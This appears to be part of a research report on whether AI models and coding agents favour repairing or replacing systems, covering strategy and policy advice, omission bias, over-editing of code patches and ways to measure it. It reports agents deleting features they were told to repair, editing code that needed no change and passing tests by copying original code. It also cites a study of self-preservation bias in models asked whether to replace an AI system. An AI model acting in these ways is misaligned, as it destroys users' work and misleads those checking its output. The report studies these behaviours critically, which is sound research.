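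Romasanta and colleagues attribute the preferences to the models' training text, where "augmentation" (helping employees) sounds progressive and "commoditization" (competing on price with much the same product as everyone else) sounds outdated. If they are right, the wording of the questions may account for part of the result. Few managers would call their own plan commoditization, though plenty of successful retailers are proud of their low prices. A model might answer differently if asked to choose between distinctive products and low prices.

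*Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order*, a small follow-up study, casts some doubt on the finding that context hardly matters. It covers 240 runs with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four of the dilemmas. When the prompt described a specific organization, GPT-4o reversed its recommendation and became more definite, with "direct" answers rising from 72 to 98 percent. When told outright to argue against the fashionable side, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to comply 75 percent of the time and GPT-4o 27.5 percent. If the runs were split evenly across the two models, four dilemmas and three kinds of prompt, these percentages represent 30 and 11 answers out of 40. This suggests that the two models behave differently, but the sample is too small to overturn the larger study.

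### How close these choices come to replacement

The models reportedly also preferred incremental to radical innovation. This result deserves less weight than the others because neither the article's abstract nor the University of Duisburg-Essen's summary states which kind they preferred. The result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that models repeat buzzwords, since "disruption" has been fashionable in business for decades.

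Even a firm result on radical innovation would reveal little about replacement, because a company can do either without the other. A carmaker can develop a radically new engine with its existing departments, or it can break up all its departments to make small improvements to the old engine faster.

The choice between augmenting employees' work and automating it is more relevant here. Automation replaces people with machines, whereas augmentation keeps their jobs and adds a tool. Models nearly always chose augmentation. This is weak evidence against a general preference for replacement, although models may only be giving the answer that employees would like to hear.

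Models also often avoid the choice by recommending both strategies at once, such as distinctive products and the lowest costs, when the question allows it. According to Rogelberg, ChatGPT sometimes did so even when the researchers asked for one or the other. Strategy specialists consider such combinations risky because they leave a company without clear priorities. If models responded the same way to a question about a failing department, they would advise repairing it while building its successor. The company would then pay for both, much as a programmer has to maintain the duplicate functions that coding agents leave behind.

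People who work with a model may have more options too. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports a randomized trial of 305 MBA students in which those helped by a language model produced more strategic alternatives. A longer list is useful if it includes a repair the students would have missed, but someone still has to choose among the options.

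### Four chatbots on nine environmental problems

The first tests of policy advice used much older models. Hamish van der Ven of the University of British Columbia and his colleagues wrote 14 prompts to use for each of nine environmental problems, from climate change to plastic in the sea. The prompts asked about each problem's definition, evidence, causes, consequences and possible solutions. Anthropocene's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* (2025) reports that three researchers separately put every prompt to four chatbots, which makes 14 × 9 × 4 × 3 = 1,512 answers. The team then checked the answers for kinds of bias that earlier studies had identified and counted how often particular words occurred.

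The results, published in Environmental Research Letters in 2025, showed that the chatbots mostly proposed incremental measures and rarely anything that would upset the economic, social or political order. Van der Ven was surprised at how often they recommended public awareness and education, which he thinks the evidence shows to be ineffective. He adds in UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?* that they did not mention dismantling colonialism or rethinking endless economic growth, and tended to suggest what he calls soft changes, such as wider use of sustainable technologies.

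Wider use of such technologies can be a large change. A country that swaps its coal plants for wind farms has replaced most of its power supply but kept its economy and its form of government. Van der Ven would probably call this change soft, but an engineer at the power company would not. The study is good evidence that these chatbots avoided proposals to replace the economic system, but weaker evidence that they preferred repairs to replacements at every level below that.

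Van der Ven calls the answers biased partly because he thinks small steps are far too slow to prevent environmental crises. Dror made a similar objection to Lindblom, arguing that small steps suit only a situation that is already tolerable. Van der Ven's view is reasonable for climate change, but someone who rejects it could read the same 1,512 answers as ordinary caution. Giving the same prompts to civil servants or environmental scientists would show whether the chatbots are more cautious than professional policy advisers.

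The chatbots were ChatGPT and GPT-4 from OpenAI and Claude Instant and Claude 2 from Anthropic, all released by mid-2023. Anthropocene reports that the newer chatbots were as biased as the older ones, but they were released only months apart, so the comparison is little help in predicting how models from late 2026 would answer.

### Two models on Chinese social security

Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, found that one model was bolder than human researchers and another was not. They took the 61 papers that a leading Chinese social security journal published in 2024 and dropped those that were purely theoretical or had few or vague recommendations. They then drew ten at random while trying to cover as many topics as possible. The topics included pensions, elderly care and insurance for delivery riders.

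The researchers removed the policy recommendations from each paper and gave the rest to two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. They switched off internet search so the models couldn't look up the missing recommendations. The prompt asked for "actionable policy recommendations". Three experts then read each paper and ranked three sets of recommendations, one from each model and one from the paper's human author, without being told who wrote them.

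DeepSeek-R1 ranked first on nine of the ten papers and second to the human author on the other. GPT-4o ranked last on nine. The experts praised DeepSeek-R1 for systematic reforms that coordinated several departments, for new ideas and for numerical targets. They also found its proposals more expensive, riskier and more likely to meet resistance than the human ones. They thought GPT-4o's proposals were vague and too weak to change much.

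The recommendations on delivery riders show what the experts meant by "systematic". The human author wanted officials to enforce the rules on who counts as an employee, and to build on local trials so that riders could get injury insurance without an employer. DeepSeek-R1 proposed a legal category between employee and non-employee, automatic deductions by the delivery platforms and blockchain records of orders and hours. It also proposed credit ratings for companies, a points system to reward people for paying contributions, refunds for healthy young members and self-service terminals at delivery depots. Its long-term plan, for more than five years ahead, was to separate social security from employment completely and rebuild it around occupational risk.

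That last step would replace the basis of the whole system. Nearly all the earlier steps only add things, so most of the plan looks more like the addition bias found in people than a preference for tearing systems down. The order is also fairly cautious, with wider trials first, then national rules for transferring benefits and for joining one type of insurance at a time, and the replacement last. This is close to the order Etzioni recommended.

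DeepSeek-R1's forecasts are more worrying than the ambition of its proposals. It described the fiscal cost of the riders plan as controllable and predicted little social resistance, but the experts' main complaints about its proposals in general included high costs and strong resistance. If a model regularly underestimates costs, replacement will look worthwhile too often, even if the model has no preference for it.

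On families caring for disabled elderly people, the human author was bolder than GPT-4o. The author wanted to make the family, rather than the elderly person, the unit of policy, and to step in before a sudden disability overwhelmed the household. GPT-4o proposed easier access to subsidies, more community care and campaigns to promote respect for parents, which Ke and colleagues describe as treating symptoms. One of the two models was therefore bolder than the human researchers and the other less bold, which counts against the idea that language models share one general tendency.

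Parts of the study's design favored long and ambitious answers. The prompt asked for recommendations and didn't include leaving a policy alone as an option. Ke and colleagues sorted the proposals for riders under ten headings, and DeepSeek-R1 made proposals under nine of them, compared with six for the human author. Thoroughness appeals to experts who judge a plan on paper and don't have to fund it. To hide which proposals were human, the team had DeepSeek-R1 condense the human ones into bullet points. Other experts checked that the meaning was preserved, but a shortened argument may still be less persuasive than the original.

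Ke and colleagues describe their study as exploratory, and ten papers and three experts are enough for that. It came out in April 2025 and tested models that companies have since replaced several times. The experts' label "systematic" also covers more than replacement. It includes a reform that coordinates five ministries, even if all five carry on as before.

### Omission bias

Some of the cautious advice could come from a reluctance to recommend any action. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. In 2025, Cheung, Maier and Lieder tested language models on 13 pairs of moral dilemmas and found a stronger omission bias in the models than in people. Lee, Song and colleagues built a larger test, with 218 pairs, in *OMIT the Action* (October 2026).

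The pairs separate a preference for doing nothing from a preference for a particular outcome. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies badly injured in the road. A friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely.

| | The friend is waiting for the driver's word | The friend will go ahead unless the driver objects |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will you have your friend kill the deer? | Will you stop your friend? |
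| Yes | The deer dies quickly | The deer goes on suffering |
| No | The deer goes on suffering | The deer dies quickly |

A model that consistently favors a quick death answers yes to the first question and no to the second. A model that consistently opposes killing the deer answers no and then yes. Two noes count as omission bias, because the model accepts whatever would have happened anyway. Two yeses count as action bias. Lee and colleagues report how often each pattern occurred in 13 models, including these:

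| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

If the inconsistent answers were random slips, they would split about evenly between the first two columns. Claude Sonnet 4.5's clearly don't, so its 17.9 percent reflects a real lean toward inaction. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 show no clear lean, and Gemini 2.0 Flash leans toward action. Lee and colleagues compared two model sizes in each of three families, and the larger model had less omission bias every time. For example, the rate was 49 percent for the smaller Llama 3.1 model and 11 percent for the larger one.

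These rates are higher than most dilemmas would produce. Lee and colleagues had a language model answer 657 pairs as each of five moral philosophers, and kept the pairs on which at least two of the philosophers consistently favored opposite outcomes. For the five models added in a second round, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, omission bias averaged 16.6 percent on the kept pairs and 5.7 percent on a sample of the rejected ones.

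The models also had to answer only yes or no, which people don't usually ask for when they want advice on something like a pension system. When the researchers told the eight models in the main test to think step by step before answering, the average rate of omission bias fell from 30 to 14 percent. Action bias rose from 6 to 14 percent, so some of the improvement came from models shifting to the opposite bias. Another prompt, which told the models to imagine the same situation with the default reversed, raised omission bias to 57 percent. Unlike the more successful prompts, it asked for a tentative answer before the reasoning, and Lee and colleagues suspect that models stick with an early no and then justify it.

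Earlier studies cited by Lee and colleagues found that models' choices can depend on the order and wording of the options. A test of business advice that forces a choice between two strategies is therefore more convincing if the researchers also ask the question with the options in reverse order.

### What moral dilemmas can say about changing a system

Omission bias is only indirectly relevant to system change, since repair and replacement are both actions. An adviser with a strong omission bias would leave a faulty billing program or booking office alone. The bias doesn't predict whether the adviser would repair or replace it if doing nothing were not an option.

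Omission bias also doesn't always protect the existing system. In some of the templates for the OMIT dilemmas, a predecessor has already set something in motion and the decision-maker has the authority to cancel it. Suppose a new manager learns that the hospital's booking office will close on Monday unless someone intervenes. An adviser with omission bias would let it close, even though the same adviser would not have recommended closing it if nobody had made the arrangements. Similarly, if CloudFormation is about to replace a database, an assistant that is reluctant to intervene would favor replacement. A test of status quo bias, in which researchers swap which option is labeled as the present arrangement, addresses this report's question more directly.

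Results from dilemmas may not carry over to practical work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned toward inaction in dilemmas about injured deer and unpaid debts, but coding agents in Gloaguen and colleagues' test, some of them running on closely related models, often changed code that needed no change. One likely reason is that a bug report already asks for an edit, so changing the code is the expected response and an agent must decide to leave it alone. A company that asks a model for a "transformation plan" may create the same expectation of change.

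## How prompts, tools and training change the size of an edit

Tests on short functions show that instructions and training can reduce over-editing, so it is not a fixed preference. Adding one clause to the prompt cuts the excess by about a third, and a modest amount of training can cut it further. But models given the same instruction still over-edit by different amounts, and nobody has shown in a controlled test that an instruction shrinks the patches agents write for large projects.

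### Asking for a small edit

Zhu and colleagues also ran their test with "but keep as much of the original code as possible" added to the request. This lowered the excess edit distance in all 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, from an average of 0.195 to 0.131. The share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points, to 83.7 percent.

The models that over-edited most also improved most. With the clause, GPT-5.5's excess at its highest reasoning setting fell from 0.30 to 0.16, while Claude Opus 4.7's fell only from 0.07 to 0.06. GPT-5.5 with the clause still had about twice the excess of Claude Opus 4.7 without it, so an instruction can narrow the gap between models without closing it.

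The wording also matters. Zhu and colleagues tried several instructions on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B:

| Added instruction | Repairs that pass the tests | Average excess edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Locate the bug, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Stay within three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |

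The three-line limit controlled edit size best, but it suits this test unusually well because every planted bug can be fixed by changing at most two lines. Someone fixing a real bug doesn't know the right limit in advance.

Instructions worked less reliably in *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke and colleagues), which added a request for "minimal changes" to prompts for repairing code in Python and in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. The request helped Gemini 2.0 Flash in both languages. With GPT-4 on Verilog, the share of repairs that were correct and no larger than the reference fix rose from 2 to 22 percent, but the share that were correct at any size fell from 70 to 56 percent. Both models are now old, so the result is mainly a warning that asking for small edits can lower accuracy.

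### Why the same request may fail in a large project

Luo and colleagues grouped the 28 repair systems in their study by how explicitly their prompts included a request for small patches. On average, systems with an explicit request changed 209 percent more lines than the developers did, systems with only a hint changed 50 percent more, and systems with no request changed 191 percent more. Luo and colleagues conclude that wording matters far less than how a system produces its repairs.

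The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. Zhu and colleagues changed one clause and kept the same model, whereas Luo and colleagues compared different systems with different models and tools. Teams whose agents write long patches have the most reason to ask for short ones, so the systems with explicit requests might have done even worse without them. Luo and colleagues describe these results as associations, not causal effects.

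A request for small edits may also conflict with other instructions. The prompt that *SWE-Edit* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) used for real bug reports asks for "minimal changes" to files other than tests, but a later step tells the agent to think about edge cases and make sure the fix handles them. An agent can reasonably read the second instruction as a request for defensive checks, which make patches longer.

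The tasks differ too. In a broken ten-line function, nearly all the code is correct, so "keep the original" is a precise instruction. Fixing a bug in a large project may require a new function or a changed interface, and the model can't tell from that instruction how much new code is enough.

Nobody has tested any of these explanations. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* describes a plan to test preservation prompts on whole repositories but doesn't carry it out. Users can expect such prompts to help with small fixes, but how much they help with large ones is still unknown.

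### Reasoning effort and model size

More reasoning doesn't reliably shrink edits. Zhu and colleagues report results for 19 models run with both more and less reasoning. With the plain prompt, the excess was lower with more reasoning for 11 models and higher for 8. GPT-5.4's excess rose from 0.33 to 0.39, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 0.15 to 0.11. A model can use the extra reasoning to find the faulty line or to think of more inputs that might crash the function.

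Larger models fix more bugs, but their successful fixes don't get steadily smaller. Zhu and colleagues tested one family, Qwen2.5-Coder, at sizes from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The excess in successful fixes was 0.108 at 14 billion parameters and 0.127 at 32 billion. Comparisons with the smallest models aren't very informative, because those models fix so few bugs that their averages cover only the easiest ones.

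### Training a model to edit less

Zhu and colleagues also tried to change the default itself. They took a small model, Qwen3-4B, and trained it on 4,141 programs that they had broken in one to ten places. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each task many times and training makes its higher-scoring attempts more likely. For each broken program, the model wrote 16 repairs, and each repair received a reward:

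reward = 0.1 − excess, if the repair passes the tests

reward = −0.2, if it fails

A passing repair as small as the reference patch gets a reward of 0.1, while one with an excess above 0.3 gets less than a failed repair. In the earlier average-price example, the repair that added a check for a zero count had an excess of 0.48. Its reward would be −0.38, which is lower than the reward for leaving the bug in place, even though the check is sensible. The penalty depends heavily on the length of the function. In a function of 110 tokens, the same check would produce an excess of only about 0.06 and a reward of 0.04.

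Zhu and colleagues also trained copies of the model with parts of the reward removed to find out which parts mattered. They tested every copy on 20 kinds of bug that were not in the training set. The copy rewarded only for passing tests had an average excess of 0.189, compared with 0.050 for the copy trained with the full reward. The full-reward copy also fixed slightly more bugs, 78.2 percent compared with 73.5 percent. The size penalty clearly made the edits smaller. But the paper gives no figure for the untrained model on the same test, so we can't tell whether training on correctness alone made edits larger than before.

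A follow-up with one bug per program does include the untrained model, and training with the full reward lowered its excess from 0.089 to 0.024 while leaving the pass rate almost unchanged. The excess also fell, from 0.114 to 0.060, on real bugs in Java, a language that was not in the training data. However, the model fixed only about 7 percent of these Java bugs both before and after training.

### Imitation fails on new kinds of bug

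A simpler method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Zhu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three methods that learn from fixed examples:

| What the model learned from | Pass rate, familiar bug types | Pass rate, new bug types | Excess, new bug types | Change in general coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference patches | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
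| Its own smallest correct repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| Its smallest correct repair paired with its largest, as good and bad examples | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| The reward above | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

The model trained to imitate reference patches fixed almost all the familiar bugs but failed on more than half of the new ones. In the one-bug follow-up, this training made the model much worse at repair: it fixed 39.0 percent of the programs, compared with 74.5 percent without it. This is probably because the model learned to reverse the specific kinds of damage in its training set, such as a shifted list index, instead of learning to find a fault and leave the rest of the code alone. Its tiny amount of excess editing on new bugs is misleading because the measure covers only the repairs that passed.

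### A preference or a skill

Zhu and colleagues argue that making small edits is largely a matter of preference rather than a new skill the model has to learn. Their evidence comes from training adapters, small sets of extra parameters, while leaving the original model unchanged. An adapter's rank controls its size. With a rank-64 adapter, the model reached an excess of 0.051, almost the same as after training all of its parameters.

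This result is suggestive but not decisive, because an adapter can also teach a model new skills. The smallest adapter, of rank 1, left the excess at 0.166. The excess kept falling as the rank rose to 64, whereas the pass rate stopped improving at rank 16. If editing less took only a simple change to the model, the smaller adapters should have done better. The prompt experiment is better evidence for the preference view, because a model that makes a smaller, correct repair when asked already had the skill.

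### PRepair

Ke and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that ordinary training can cause over-editing. They trained two small models to repair code, rewarding them only for passing tests. As training went on, the repairs became more accurate and also larger, until the number of changed lines exceeded 60 percent of the length of the broken program.

Their own method, PRepair, starts by having the model break correct programs itself. It writes 32 broken versions of each program, and the researchers keep four that differ as much as possible. The model then practices repairing them under a reward that takes size into account:

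1. The model writes a group of repairs for one broken program.
2. If too few of them pass the tests, every passing repair earns 1 and every failure earns 0, so the model concentrates on correctness.
3. If enough pass (80 percent in the best version), each passing repair loses a small amount, at most 0.05, depending on how its size compares with that of the other passing repairs.

Under PRepair's reward, a passing repair always scores higher than a failing one, which isn't true of Zhu and colleagues' reward. PRepair's reward also doesn't use a reference patch, so it is easier to apply to bugs that nobody has fixed yet. The results are for the larger of the two models, which has 7 billion parameters. A repair counts as "precise" if it passes the tests and changes no more lines than the reference fix.

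| Training | Python, correct | Python, precise | Verilog, correct | Verilog, precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Reward for correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| PRepair | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

On Verilog, training for correctness alone fixed more bugs but made precise repairs much rarer. PRepair fixed just as many, and nearly all of its correct repairs were precise. The Verilog result may overstate the improvement, because Ke and colleagues created the test and training bugs in much the same way and from the same collection of programs. The improvement was smaller but still large on the Python test, which used bugs that people had planted.

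The 80 percent threshold seems to matter less than the size penalty. When Ke and colleagues applied the same penalty from the start, whatever the pass rate, 81.7 percent of the Python repairs were precise, practically the same as with the threshold.

PRepair has not worked on whole repositories. Luo and colleagues used it to write patches for 500 bug reports that four existing systems had attempted, and it solved 49 to 102 fewer than those systems did. Ke and colleagues designed PRepair for single functions and small models, so the failure may be due more to the models than to the reward.

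### Why ordinary training might produce large edits

The experiments show that rewarding small models for passing tests can make their edits larger, and that penalizing edit size can reverse this. Whether the same thing happened to GPT-5.5 or other leading models is unknown, because neither team could examine how companies had trained them. The differences between companies' models are consistent with training affecting edit size, but they don't show which part of training is responsible.

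The two teams also explain over-editing differently. Ke and colleagues think that a model trained only on correctness stops trying to locate the bug and instead makes large changes that might happen to be correct. One result supports them. After correctness-only training on Python, a model's pass rate on Verilog fell from 57.1 to 48.8 percent, which would be surprising if it had become better at finding faults. Zhu and colleagues suggest instead that models respond as if someone had asked for robust code, and that the preservation clause works by correcting this misunderstanding. The clause does work, but it would also work if models over-edited for some other reason, so its success doesn't settle which explanation is right.

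Most leading models changed less code than developers did when fixing bugs in real projects. If companies train these models on tests, the smaller patches suggest that such training doesn't always lead to large edits.

### Whole-file rewriting and find-and-replace

An agent can usually change a file in one of two ways. With find-and-replace, the model quotes the lines to change and supplies new ones, and the harness replaces them. With whole-file rewriting, the model writes out the entire new file. Find-and-replace uses far fewer tokens, but the edit fails if the quoted lines differ from the file by even one space. When Zhang and colleagues tested the model Kimi K2 on 100 bug reports, about a quarter of its edits failed with a standard find-and-replace tool.

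A model can rewrite a whole file and still produce a small patch. If it rewrites a 400-line file to fix one line and copies the other 399 exactly, the patch changes only that line. But each copied line is another chance to alter something. If the model altered 1 percent of them, the patch would have about five changed lines instead of one.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to choose between the two methods for each edit. Agents using this model solved 69.9 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 69.4 percent for agents limited to find-and-replace, and their main model cost 12 percent less to run. The difference in solved tasks is too small to mean much. The choice of method affected cost, but the researchers didn't measure the size of the patches, so the study doesn't show whether it also affects over-editing.

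Other evidence suggests that the harness has little influence and that the amount of unneeded code depends mainly on the model. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* compares patches from the same models in different harnesses, using tasks solved in both. For three models, 92.6 percent of the code in an average patch was needed in Claude Code, compared with 92.3 percent in GitHub's Copilot harness. The other comparisons were similarly close. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of whole-file rewriting, which could still matter.

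Luo and colleagues found that systems that repeatedly revised a patch made changes that were on average 406 percent larger than the developers', compared with 96 percent for systems that didn't. Revision may not be the cause, since the systems also differed in other ways. In the Copilot trajectories, 29 percent of the code blocks that agents wrote while revising a fix were unneeded, only slightly more than the 25 percent for first attempts.

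### Removing extra code afterwards

A harness could also let the agent write a long patch and then trim it. Deleting leftover debugging code would shorten the patch only a little, because just 4 percent of the unneeded code blocks in the Copilot trajectories were written while the agent was exploring or reproducing the bug. Agents wrote 83 percent of them as part of the fix. Stopping an agent as soon as its own tests passed also barely helped, because it had already written most of the unneeded code by then.

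Goel, Steenhoek and Hu tried two other methods. In a self-audit, a model received the finished patch, usually its own, and had to justify or drop each block. In test-based pruning, a program removed one block at a time and left it out if the agent's tests and the project's existing tests still passed. A block counted as unneeded if the benchmark's tests passed without it and the developer's version didn't behave the same way.

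The self-audit removed 36 percent of the unneeded code blocks, and 66 percent of the blocks it removed were unneeded. Pruning removed 67 percent of the unneeded blocks, but only 46 percent of the blocks it removed were unneeded, so it removed more needed blocks than unneeded ones. After the self-audit, 98 percent of the patches still solved the task, compared with 89 percent after pruning. Pruning could be used on only 2,495 of 6,724 patches, because the rest had no suitable tests to run.

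Given these figures, the self-audit is the better choice for most users, because having to review a few unneeded lines is a smaller problem than a patch that no longer fixes the bug. Pruning makes more sense where the tests are thorough, since most of its mistakes involved behavior that no available test checked.

Luo and colleagues trained a separate model, RECAP, to shorten finished patches. Across four systems, the patches were on average 242 percent longer than the developers' changes before RECAP shortened them and 4 percent longer afterward. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with no special training for the job, also shortened the patches, but each system then solved 29 to 44 fewer tasks. With RECAP, three systems solved slightly more tasks and one solved slightly fewer.

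RECAP broke between 19 and 28 working patches from each system, which those totals don't show because it also repaired 23 to 43 that had failed. In another version, the harness ran the benchmark's tests on each shortened patch and kept the original if the new one failed. This version couldn't break a working patch by the benchmark's standard, but it relied on tests for the fix, which a programmer facing a new bug usually doesn't have.

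## How a preference for replacement could be measured

Studies of edit size have shown how to get agents to write shorter patches, but not whether agents tend to repair a faulty system or replace it. Testing that requires cases where the agent could do either and the better choice is known. Researchers have built most of the parts of such a test for other purposes, but apparently nobody has combined them.

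### Why patch size is the wrong measure

Patch size doesn't show whether an agent chose repair or replacement. Changing one port number can make CloudFormation replace a database, while a repair can touch forty files. Excess edit distance has the same weakness. Reverting blocks one at a time can show that the new code is needed, but not that the agent was right to discard the old code.

Size is also a poor guide to whether an edit strays from the task. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* looked for blocks of agents' code outside every function the developer had changed. In a random pair of one such stray block and one other block, the stray block would be larger about 48 percent of the time, no better than chance. The block-reverting method would pick out the stray block about 72 percent of the time, counting ties as half.

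The shortest patch can even be the most destructive. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted violations of project rules in 25 pull requests that each added a small feature. Three Claude models were told to review each pull request, fix any problems and keep the changes minimal, and each model did this five times per pull request. Claude Fable 5.1 removed the new feature in 44 of 125 runs, Sonnet 5.5 in 31 and Haiku 4.5 in 13. If a repair only has to remove the violation, Fable 5.1 scores 80 percent and Sonnet 5.5 scores 72 percent. If it must also compile and keep the feature, their scores fall to 45 and 46 percent.

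Wynter's company sells a tool that reports such violations and deletions, but these runs didn't use it. When Fable 5.1 had the tool's reports, it produced a working repair in 93 percent of runs, so repairs were nearly always possible. This is some of the clearest evidence of agents deleting code they could have fixed, but it isn't evidence of replacement, because nothing took the feature's place. The features were also new, so deleting one returned the project to its earlier state, and a cautious maintainer might reject a bad pull request for the same reason.

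### The parts of a better test

| Part | What exists | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Matched cases | Sets of questions in which one changed fact reverses the right answer | Sets in which the right answer is repair or replacement |
| Switching point | Curves showing how often models act as the case for acting gets stronger | Varying the cost of replacement around a known break-even point |
| Label swap | Pairs of management options that take turns as the existing arrangement | Pairs of faulty systems that an agent can repair or replace |
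| Both errors | The formulas, and benchmarks that use them | Results for agents and people on the same replacement decisions |
| Behavior | Records of what agents check, and scales of reversibility | Applying them to decisions to replace a system |

### Matched cases

If every system in the test should be replaced, an agent that always recommends replacement will appear to have good judgment. The test therefore needs some systems that should be repaired and some that should be replaced, with the two groups otherwise as similar as possible.

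In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built matched questions about whether to use a tool. A humidifier helps in a very dry room and does harm in a dangerously wet one, and a dehumidifier does the reverse. Pairing each device with each room gives four questions that require the same knowledge, so a model can answer them all correctly only if its answers depend on the state of the room. Gloaguen and colleagues similarly gave agents the same code projects with a bug unfixed, partly fixed or fully fixed.

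For replacement, the reported fault would stay the same and one fact about the system would change. These cases are invented:

| Reported fault | Repair is right if | Replacement is right if |
|---|---|---|
| A billing program subtracts a discount twice | The program runs on supported software | The software it runs on no longer gets security updates and has no upgrade |
| A booking office loses referrals | Letters go missing at one handover between clerks | A regional service can take over all the bookings reliably at half the cost |
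| A housing benefit stops at an income limit | The government can afford to reduce payments gradually | A national benefit starting next year will cover the same tenants |

The fact that determines whether repair or replacement is better should be in the project's files or the office's records, where the agent has to find it. If the question states that fact, the test measures only reading comprehension.

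Some test cases should need no change, because otherwise researchers could mistake a habit of changing things for a preference between repair and replacement. Wynter included five correct pull requests, with 25 runs per model. Working alone, Haiku 4.5 edited the code in 16 runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all 25. Fable 5.1 edited it in 20 and removed the feature in the other five.

Researchers also have to establish whether repair or replacement is the better choice in each test case. For code, they could have agents repair one copy of a program and rewrite another, then compare the resources each approach took and run both versions against hidden tests. This would provide the comparison that the famous rewrites lack, though it wouldn't reveal problems that appear only after years of use.

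Such an experiment is rarely possible with organizations and policies, so researchers would have to rely on experts' judgment. The experts should commit to an answer before they see any agent's recommendation, and researchers should keep only the cases on which most of them agree. A panel of language models can't replace the experts. Lee and colleagues used one to find difficult moral dilemmas, but say they didn't intend it to define the correct answers.

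Existing benchmarks could supply some of the code. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 migrations in which an agent has to move a whole project to different technology. Researchers would need to remove the instruction to migrate and describe only the problem that the migration was supposed to solve. *CodeTaste* (2026) tests whether agents can work out for themselves which parts of a real project need restructuring.

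Hong and colleagues also check whether a migration really happened, because an agent can pass the tests by copying the original implementation. Of the 340 runs that passed this check, only 26 percent passed all of the benchmark's fixed checks on behavior. The correct answer to a case depends partly on who will do the work, because an agent that does rewrites badly is right to avoid some that a skilled team should attempt.

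### The switching point

Matched cases show only how often an agent chooses wrongly. To measure how large a loss it will accept in order to replace a system, researchers could give it the same case many times and change only the cost of replacement. The break-even point is where this cost equals the upkeep that replacement would save.

Suppose a new billing program would save $200,000 over its lifetime. The table shows how often two imaginary agents replace the old program at different costs, in thousands of dollars.

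| Cost of replacement | Net benefit | Agent A replaces | Agent B replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +100 | 98% | 65% |
| 150 | +50 | 90% | 62% |
| 200 | 0 | 80% | 60% |
| 250 | −50 | 60% | 58% |
| 300 | −100 | 30% | 55% |

Agent A responds to cost but switches too late. Its replacement rate falls to half when replacement costs about $267,000, so it tends to accept a loss of up to $67,000. Agent B hardly responds to cost, and its replacement rate never falls to half in this range, so it has no meaningful switching point. It seems to replace out of habit, with little regard for the case.

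Dong and colleagues fit a curve of this kind to models' answers. Applied to replacement, it would be:

share of runs that replace = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(x − τ)))

Here x is the net benefit of replacing, a is how sharply the agent responds to it, and τ is the net benefit at which the agent replaces half the time. An unbiased agent has a τ of 0, and an agent with a negative τ replaces too readily. Agent A's τ is about −67.

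Their results also show why researchers should publish the whole curve rather than τ alone. The models responded to whether a tool would help but hardly to how much. For 9 of the 21 models with well-determined results, the share of "yes" answers never reached half, so the switching point came from the fitted curve rather than from the data.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) ran the closest existing test of replacement in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They asked 23 models whether to replace one AI system with another whose average benchmark score was up to five points higher. When acting as neutral judges, models often kept the old system if the gap was small and switched as it grew. This is some evidence against a general preference for replacement. But the scenarios didn't specify any downside to switching, so we can't work out how large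 a gap would justify it or whether the models switched too early or too late.

A test for this preference should have two versions, one that gives the agent the costs and one that makes it estimate them. An agent that switches from replacement to repair at the right point in the first version but too late in the second underestimates what replacement costs. Its owner should then improve its cost estimates, perhaps by giving it records of past projects, because it chooses well when it has the right figures.

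### Swapping the existing system

An agent might also replace a system because it prefers the new design, or keep one just because it is already there. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, separated these explanations by asking each question twice. Both versions described a manager choosing between the same two options, but the second version swapped which option was the status quo. A model that judged only the merits would choose the same option both times.

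On average, the 20 models tested leaned toward whichever option was not the status quo. This is the most direct published evidence of a general preference for change, and it is the opposite of the bias psychologists usually find in people. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and none of the questions included repairing the existing arrangement as an option. Asking a manager to make a decision may also suggest that something is wrong with the existing arrangement.

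The same method could work for choices between repair and replacement. Suppose a hospital can take bookings through ward clerks or a central desk. In one version of the test, the hospital uses clerks, who are losing referrals, and in the other it uses the desk, which is losing just as many. The agent can repair the current system or switch to the alternative.

| Clerks in place | Desk in place | Interpretation |
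|---|---|---|
| Repair | Repair | Leans toward the existing system |
| Replace | Replace | Leans toward replacement |
| Repair | Replace | Prefers clerks |
| Replace | Repair | Prefers the desk |

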